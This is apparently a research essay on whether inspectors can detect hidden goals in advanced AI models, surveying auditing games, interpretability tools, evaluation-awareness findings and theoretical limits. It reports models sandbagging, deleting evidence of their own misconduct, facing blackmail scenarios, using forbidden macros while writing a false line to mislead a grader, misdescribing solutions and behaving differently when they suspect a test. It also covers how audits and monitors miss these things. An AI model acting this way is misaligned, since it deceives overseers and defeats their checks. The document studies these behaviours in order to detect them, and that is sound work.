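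White-box tools sometimes helped too. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But two of the black-box tools with a helper model reached 15.

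The target's training made a large difference. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. Text completion with a helper model succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

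Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent still had to think of the right suspicion, which is much harder than checking a specific one. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

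Haiku 4.5 often couldn't use what the tools extracted, so these results don't show that the activations lacked the information. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent also has to make ten guesses every time, so it would report ten suspected behaviours in a harmless model too. Treaty inspectors would have a somewhat easier task in one respect, since they might only need to establish that a model had some goal incompatible with the agreement, not name the exact behaviour.

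### Secrets and deliberate underperformance

Black-box methods also did best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The study tested three kinds of model, each trained to use a piece of information while denying having it. One gives hints about a secret word without stating it, another follows a disguised instruction in its prompt, and the third adapts its advice to the user's gender. A small language model then tried to guess each secret from what different tools had extracted.

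The most reliable technique was to supply the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. White-box methods also helped the auditor in all three cases, but less. The researchers expected the secrets to appear in the activations because a model has to represent information to use it. They seem to have been right, although it was still easier to get the models to write the secrets down.

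This may depend on how the models learned to keep secrets. If training teaches a model to be evasive only in its usual role as an assistant, an auditor can get around the evasion by changing the role or the start of the answer. A superhuman model with its own reasons for secrecy might keep a secret in any role. The auditors also knew what kind of secret to look for, and when it was the user's gender, they had only two options, whereas a treaty inspector would have to consider many more possibilities.

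The UK AI Security Institute organised a game closer to a treaty inspection, because its red team tried to cause both misses and false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could. A model might do this to make developers think it has no dangerous abilities.

The main game had five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model unless their input contained a particular cue. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on computer-security exercises. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models. In a second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train them.

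| Phase | Underperforming models caught | Underperforming models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training allowed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase, the blue team caught Oak but recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. In the second, it caught Cedar but became less sure about Oak, and finally put the chance that Oak was underperforming at 49%. It gave the same estimate for one of the harmless models. The rules counted a harmless model as cleared at 50% or less, so the estimate was correct for that model but an error for Oak.

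White-box evidence could have improved the first result. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives. The red team had seen this happen with other models, so it trained two of these five to use double negatives. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. That seems reasonable given what it knew, and it shows that inspectors need to be able to check a tool's warnings, in addition to the warnings being correct.

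Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question was much more effective. It restored the full abilities of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The blue team ran out of time to try this on every model and task. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have caught Oak and cleared one of the harmless models, although some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

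This technique can remove hidden underperformance even when it fails to reveal whether there was any. Removing a goal of seizing power in the same way seems hard. Examiners can write out the correct answer to a chemistry question, but a demonstration of good behaviour might teach the model only what its inspectors want to see.

Auditors have done better when models made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so the test is a useful minimum check on an audit, but passing it falls well short of the treaty standard.

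### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model a little more on examples of it, which may make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues, whose work Szablewski and colleagues discuss, compared models before and after such training and found that amplifying the average difference in activations was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might not leave such a concentrated trace.

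Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used two small models, each with about a billion weights, and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool could find the quirk should then come mainly from the planting method.

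One of the seven methods was meant to resemble ordinary training. The developers of OLMo 2, one of the small models, had published all its training data, so the researchers could repeat a late stage of its original training with some of the data changed to fit the quirk. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.

The researchers also trained new models on the answers of models that already had a quirk. An auditor using activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. The new models may have been harder to interpret because they learned from ordinary-looking answers rather than the unnatural examples used to plant the quirk.

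There were few other consistent patterns. A training method that hid one quirk well could leave another easy to find, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed when the researchers switched to the other small model. Mixing the examples of a quirk with an equal amount of unrelated text made the quirk harder to find in some models and easier in others. The order of the training data hardly mattered, at least for the cake quirk, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these differences.

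The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Treaty inspectors may have no such version. They could compare a superhuman model with a copy saved earlier in its training, if the developers had kept one, but a goal that arose early might be present in both.

These experiments used tiny models and trivial quirks, so they need repeating with larger models and more serious behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) provides some related evidence from medical question-answering models. It measured the side effects of planting a behaviour, as a rough guide to how realistic a model organism is, and found that these measures correlate with how easy the model is to audit. The study does not establish that realism causes the difference in how easy models are to audit, and researchers who optimised for its measures might improve their scores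 without making their models more realistic.

Natural goals could also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that had decided to underperform for its own purposes might write down its plan, at least if it needed written reasoning to work one out. But it might also notice the auditors' methods and adapt to them, which the planted models could not do. A detection rate from an auditing game could therefore be too high or too low for natural goals, and lowering it won't necessarily make it more accurate.

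### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

One way around this problem is to test tools on behaviour that models show without special training, but then nobody knows the right answer in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, solved this by running experiments. They looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts. They then changed one thing in the prompt and checked whether the behaviour changed.

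In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a script containing a function that picks a random number. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had apparently misled it, because when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim that a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some trials Opus could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder to examine the model. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. The researchers also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

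All three tools had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviour. In this test they sometimes revealed something useful, but cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the auditor cancelled out these gains. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but left out the connection between them. Where changing the prompt did alter the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of claims.

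This matters for a treaty because inspectors would similarly want to know whether a model that behaves well now would behave differently if it believed it could safely seize power. A description that mentions both power and the absence of supervision would not show whether one leads to the other. Inspectors can change an ordinary prompt and see how the model responds, as Karvonen and colleagues did. They can't easily do the same for a takeover, because a model might recognise a staged opportunity as a test.

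The study may still underestimate how much the tools could help an inspection. The models weren't hiding anything, and the transcript alone may have told Opus most of what it could learn. The researchers also let Opus read activations but not change them, because changing them could have come close to running the experiment Opus was supposed to predict. Inspectors would be free to steer a model or suppress its features. Still, the results suggest that success on planted quirks is a poor guide to how well current tools explain ordinary behaviour.

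### The number of models tested

To support a claim of 90% detection with under 5% false alarms, auditors would have to find the planted goal in 29 independent tests without a miss and correctly clear 59 harmless models in a row. The table shows how many models the main auditing studies included.

| Study | Models with planted behaviour | Kinds of behaviour | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 1 | none |
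| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 | 14 | none |
| Cywiński and colleagues | three families | 3 | none |
| Taylor and colleagues, including a trial game | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 2 |

These tests include more than 29 models with planted behaviour, but only about twenty kinds of behaviour. The games are also far from independent. All 56 AuditBench models began as Llama 3.3 70B, as did both underperforming models in the institute's main game and one of the three families of secret-keeping models. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models and single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The tests include eight harmless models, while a treaty would need 59. In the only game that included deliberate decoys, the blue team at first flagged all three harmless models.

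The sample size would matter more if auditors won nearly every game. The agent won 58% of the time with AuditBench's best tool. At that rate, it would have about a one in seven million chance of winning 29 independent games in a row. Even at the 86.6% it achieved with the same tool on the easiest group of models, the chance would be about 1.5%. Teams of people or stronger agents might do considerably better, but nobody has yet reported results close to what the standard requires against models trained to conceal their behaviour.

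Researchers could test larger samples of models, because they can now plant behaviours and run audits mostly automatically. Szablewski and colleagues made over 150 small models for one study, and a few hundred more would be affordable. Making the models varied is harder, because it requires many ways of planting goals, different underlying models and red teams that try to defeat the auditors. Even then, the red teams could plant only goals that people had thought of.

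## What audits of production models have found

Developers also use interpretability tools on models they are about to release. Any harmful goal in such a model would have come from its ordinary training, so these audits do not depend on whether planted goals resemble natural ones. But auditors have no known answer to check the results against. They can show that a tool revealed something they had missed, and sometimes confirm it with other evidence, but they cannot tell how much the tool failed to detect.

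Anthropic has published several detailed examples of such audits, many of them in system cards, the reports developers issue with new models. Most concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass an inspection and then break the treaty.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

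Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave. In one, company emails reveal the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in over 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation looked like a test.

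Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that its low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic could investigate further because it could change the model's activations. Its researchers looked for patterns that might represent the recognition of a test, and they took four of these from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation with a user, and the second describes it as having a conversation with a user. If a₁ and a₂ are the activations at the end of the two prompts, the pattern v is the difference between them:

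v = a₁ − a₂

The researchers then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations at every word fragment while it worked:

new activation = activation − s × v

They chose the strength s by trial and error, making it high enough to affect behaviour but low enough for the answers to make sense. They did the same with ten sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

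Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, on at most 8–9% of the prompts. In the compliance-scan case, the unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when one of the testing patterns was suppressed.

Almost any disturbance to a network might make it behave worse, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model's remarks about tests fell by less and it never misbehaved, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the patterns combine recognition of tests with ethical caution, so that suppressing one weakens the other. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad behaviour. The altered model also deleted the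 files without the written deliberation that usually comes before such an act, so the change may have impaired its reasoning.

The effect varied between tests.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered model | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
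| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the sabotage tests, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the temptations. In longer automated audits, suppression made the final version more willing to comply with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

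Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. This need not involve deliberate deception, since the thought of a test might remind the model of its principles. Treaty inspectors should not treat 8–9% as an estimate of how the model would behave unobserved, because it is the largest effect from 14 interventions, all on invented scenarios, and another intervention might have produced more. Even if recognising tests had no effect, the original result of no misbehaviour in 100 trials would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 3%.

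### Suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 left out

Sonnet 4.5 usually mentioned its suspicions that it was being tested. In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for suspicions that the model left unstated. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

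To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random word fragments from each response and had the NLA describe the activations at each one. They counted a response as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model agreed with them on 97%. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of responses.

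Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when a model's suspicions should have changed. It flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Adding an activation pattern associated with testing raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

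These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion, but they don't show how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test. Two flagged sessions out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations that scored only a little over 5% might not differ from ordinary use.

The measure can also miss suspicions. In the blackmail test it found awareness less often than the model wrote about it, apparently because it samples only 50 word fragments from a response of several thousand. If signs of suspicion appeared at 20 fragments out of 5,000, a random 50 would miss all of them about 82% of the time. Reading more fragments would solve only part of the problem, because the descriptions did not mention suspicion even right next to a written statement of it. The tool could therefore easily miss a suspicion that the model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente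 and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects that it is being tested.

### Faults that someone had already noticed

In the same audit, white-box tools were good at explaining behaviour that already looked wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions indicated that, long before it began to reply, the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples. This is unusually strong confirmation, because anyone with access to the data can check it without relying on the NLA.

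In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and they mentioned deception only when it wrote the answer. An attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to a particular answer, also showed that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

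White-box evidence made that behaviour look less serious, but it made a fault in Claude Mythos Preview look worse. During training, the model was given a task and told not to use macros, which are short programs that automate repeated steps. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, but nothing the model wrote revealed this. A person could have caught the violation by reading the script, so the NLA's contribution was evidence of a motive.

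Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of unstated reasoning in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered the model with the difference, as they had with the carrot couplet. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of pattern had less effect. This suggests the descriptions captured a belief that influenced the answer.

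In each of these cases, researchers knew which transcript to examine and roughly what they needed to explain. Inspectors deciding whether to approve a superhuman model that had never visibly misbehaved would not have that starting point.

### Rising scores in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has since made white-box measurements a regular part of its assessments. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, these measurements indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, with features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". They also calculated which features had influenced the model's behaviour, as described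 in the companion notes, *White-Box Interpretability*.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Its system card reports that the model's internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. If that reading is right, explaining the rules more clearly might not help much, because the model already knew it was breaking them.

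In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic says both versions voiced suspicion of testing more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

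The system card for Mythos 5.2 also includes a white-box score. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this score in detail. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings link the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

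cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious gap. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 gave at least a rough idea of the effect, whereas a figure of 43% doesn't tell inspectors how to adjust the other results of the audit.

Some outside evidence suggests that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Across a wider set of tasks, peralice at first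 mistook some of Fable 5.2's cheating for errors by the grader, because the model described its solutions falsely.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

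Mistaken guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they recognized that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which in this case called for the opposite response. The researchers caution that their test cases matched real ones only approximately. Still, inspectors would apparently need to know what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects one. NLA descriptions could in principle reveal the purpose a model has in mind, which can't be learned just by counting the transcripts in which it suspects a test.

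### When written reasoning is not enough

Hsu and Arnesen could do this analysis because the models wrote down their suspicions that they were being tested. According to Infobae, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. If a later model had the same suspicions but did not write them down, the same method would wrongly show a drop in awareness.

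Written reasoning is the easiest evidence for a human inspector to use, because anyone can read it without special tools. But Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both left considerations out of their written reasoning that seem to have affected what they did. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also did not always state its awareness of tests or its reasoning about grades. The company had already said of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 that it had no good way to decide when, or how far, to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

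More capable models may also be better at acting unnoticed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors. Anthropic did not consider these capabilities strong enough to invalidate its argument that the model was safe.

Realistic tests are also becoming harder to build. OpenAI says that each generation of its models is better at noticing artificial data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. An environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next, even if it is based on real conversations. Inspectors who can't rely on staged tests or on what a model writes have more need to examine its internals, but this doesn't make white-box tools more accurate.

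### Evidence after an incident

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The stated reason was therefore models' behaviour rather than findings from their activations. Anthropic's white-box analysis of Mythos 5 had already indicated that the model could recognise an action as wrong and take it anyway, but the rating changed only after the incidents. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, kept the rating at "low".

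Inspectors of a superintelligence could not wait for an incident, but incidents with weaker models are valuable evidence. They show how a model behaves in situations that nobody designed to test its honesty, and they give investigators a specific event to explain.

Investigators would normally begin with the commands an agent gave, the messages it sent and the reasoning it wrote. They can use these records to establish what happened, but the motive may remain unclear. OpenAI described an internal case in which an agent switched off security alerts, which looks like an attempt to escape monitoring. According to Infobae, OpenAI's explanation is that a user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the alerts. Inspectors of a superhuman model would want more than a plausible explanation, and could look in the model's activations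 for signs that it had represented the alerts as a threat to its plans.

They could do this long after the event, even if nobody recorded the activations at the time. A model's activations depend only on its weights and input, so a developer that has kept both can run the transcript through the model again and recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Later investigators could then use better tools on an old incident, much as Redwood Research proposes for judging whether an AI kept its side of a deal. But they would need the exact version of the model that was running and a complete record of its input, so outside investigators who receive only transcripts can't recompute the activations.

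### Estimating what audits miss

To calculate a detection probability from audits of real models, researchers would need to know how many problems the auditors missed:

detection probability = problems found / (problems found + problems missed)

System cards give a partial count of the goals that auditors found but no count of the goals they missed, because a missed goal doesn't appear in the report. Publishing more successful audits would not reveal how many goals were missed.

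Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two audit teams could estimate the number of problems in a model the same way. Suppose they work separately, one finds 10 problems and the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's problems, so if it also found 40% of all the problems, there are about 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain undiscovered.

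This calculation assumes that each team is as likely to find one problem as another and that one team's success doesn't affect the other's. A goal that a model conceals would probably violate both assumptions. If neither team's tools could detect it, their lists might match perfectly, and the estimate of remaining problems would then be zero. The method could give a rough lower limit on the number of ordinary faults but little information about well-hidden ones. It would also require a second team with the same access as the first.

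The developer currently does most of this work itself. Anthropic trains the models, designs many of the tests, interprets the activations and decides what to publish. It also earns money from the models it releases. Several of its findings are unflattering, which is some reason to believe them. But cheema complains that the wording on evaluation awareness is confusing and the disclosure incomplete, so readers can't tell how common evaluation awareness was in the audits.

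thezvi has a related worry about how Anthropic argues that a new model is safe. The company starts from its previous argument and lists what has changed. This makes the changes easy to follow, but Anthropic might dismiss each one as too small to matter and keep the argument after it has stopped being credible. thezvi also asks which results in the biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed the company's decision. A treaty would need to settle that before an inspection, as the IAEA did when it set targets for detection and false alarms.

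Outside organisations test some models before release. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's judgement of how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. This agreement concerns what the model can do and is weak evidence of what it would choose to do. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. thezvi's impression is that METR could run only a few tests.

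Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several NLAs for open models, so anyone with enough computing power can check whether the technique works on those models. Checking what they found in Opus 4.6 would require its weights, which Anthropic has not made public. Even approved testers may not get the version that the public will use. According to thezvi, METR examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

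## Theoretical arguments for and against reliable inspection

Nobody can yet practice inspecting a system that is better than its inspectors at everything, including concealment. Some researchers therefore use mathematics, or general facts about training, to work out what any inspection could achieve. Several of their results are theorems, so the dispute is mostly about whether the assumptions hold for inspectors who have one particular set of weights and plenty of time.

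### Rice's theorem and a single network

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. One example is never printing the word "attack". The theorem states that no single program can read the code of any given program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

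*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. Suppose someone has written a verifier that reads any model's code and correctly answers "aligned" or "misaligned". A programmer could then build a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model produces a harmful output if the verifier answers "aligned" and behaves well if it answers "misaligned". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

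To draw a conclusion about treaties from this, one has to assume that an AI is a program and that whether its goals are acceptable depends on how it behaves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes both assumptions and concludes that verifiably safe general AI is "not an engineering target deferred by current limitations", because no system can be fully general and also be certified to stay safe.

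Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the inspectors have only one program to check. For a single model, either a program that always prints "aligned" or one that always prints "misaligned" gives the right answer, and the theorem does not rule out finding out which. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the question is decidable for a network that does a fixed amount of calculation on inputs of limited length, since someone could in principle try every input. They give 2⁸⁰ possibilities as an example of a manageable number. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are already more possible prompts than that at a length of five fragments. The obstacle for one network is therefore the amount of work, and Rice's theorem does not establish how much work a method more efficient than trying every input would need.

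Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that questions about a fixed finite system are decidable, although answering them can be impractical in the worst case. He responds with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no method can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems. The theorem matters if a system keeps changing into new ones, but inspectors with a fixed file of weights don't need a method that covers all finite systems.

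The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but it allows one that answers "aligned" only when it has a proof and otherwise answers "don't know". Such a verifier would never approve a harmful model, though it would fail to approve many harmless ones. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary models. A treaty standard requires only a specified high chance of detection, which is weaker than proof.

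The model that does the opposite of what the verifier predicts is also harder to build than it sounds, because it has to run the verifier within its own computation. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each word fragment, so it can't run an inspection that takes a data centre a month in a single step. It could run the inspection over many steps, but only if someone gave it enough time and enough memory to hold the verifier.

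This problem is worse for agents, because an agent is a model running in a loop, where it can keep working and writing notes to itself. Melo and colleagues point out that the whole system may not be guaranteed to stop, even if each step is. They propose a counter that forces it to stop after a set number of steps. Inspectors could insist on such a limit, but it would make the system less useful, and there would still be far too many possible runs to check.

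Gumbau Mezquita's argument about self-modification is more relevant to a treaty. If a system can rewrite itself, a certificate for one version does not cover later versions, and no general method can determine which changes preserve safety. The parties could allow only changes that inspectors have examined. This gives up some of the benefit of self-improvement, and it fails if the system can change its behaviour without changing its weights, for instance through what it writes in its notes.

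Gumbau Mezquita argues that handing the inspection to a second AI doesn't obviously help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would be just as hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for mathematical proofs, since a small, simple program can check a proof that only a much more capable system could have found. Inspectors could trust the checker without trusting the system that wrote the proof, provided they agreed on what the proof had to show.

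### Hard searches and rival explanations

For a single network, the relevant theory is about how long an inspection would take. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this for networks made of plain layers of neurons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They defined precise versions of the questions that interpretability researchers ask, such as what is the smallest part of a network that can produce a given behaviour, and worked out how the difficulty of answering them grows with the network's size.

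Many of the questions turned out to be intractable, which means that no method can answer every case quickly unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. For example, a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Accepting approximate answers or restricting features of the network or circuit, such as the circuit's size, often doesn't make the questions tractable.

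Hardness results of this kind are about worst cases. Planning the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in the same sense, but programs have solved examples with tens of thousands of cities because those examples have structure that a program can use. Trained networks may have helpful structure too, but nobody has shown whether they are among the hard cases.

Inspectors can also ask more modest questions, some of which Adolfi and colleagues found can be answered quickly. One is to find a part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour and contains at least one neuron the part needs to do so. The part may include many unnecessary neurons, but researchers can use it as a starting point for experiments. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees. If the hardness results are right, any such method must sometimes be slow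 or return a circuit that isn't the smallest.

An imperfect explanation may be acceptable to inspectors who want to know what a model will do, because they can still use a circuit with some unnecessary neurons to predict a violation. It is less useful to inspectors who want to show that there is nothing else in the network, because they are most concerned with what the circuit leaves out.

A mechanism that fits the evidence may also not be the right one. Suppose a small network reads two switches, A and B, each set to 0 or 1, and computes:

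u = A + B

v = max(0, A + B − 1)

The network answers yes if u − 2v is more than ½, which happens when exactly one switch is on. One inspector says that the network counts the switches that are on and answers yes if the number is odd. Another says that u checks whether any switch is on, v checks whether more than one is, and the network answers yes if only the first check succeeds. Both explanations predict all four answers and pass the kind of test used in causal scrubbing, where researchers swap in values from inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent.

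If a third switch is connected in the same way and all three are on, u is 3, v is 2, and u − 2v is −1, so the network outputs no. The odd-number explanation, which was correct for every input the first network could receive, wrongly predicts yes for this new kind of input.

Experiments on small networks have found a similar ambiguity. Several incompatible explanations can fit one network, and an explanation that passes every swap test may match several parts of the network equally well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the same problem in language models, where researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they carry out the analysis.

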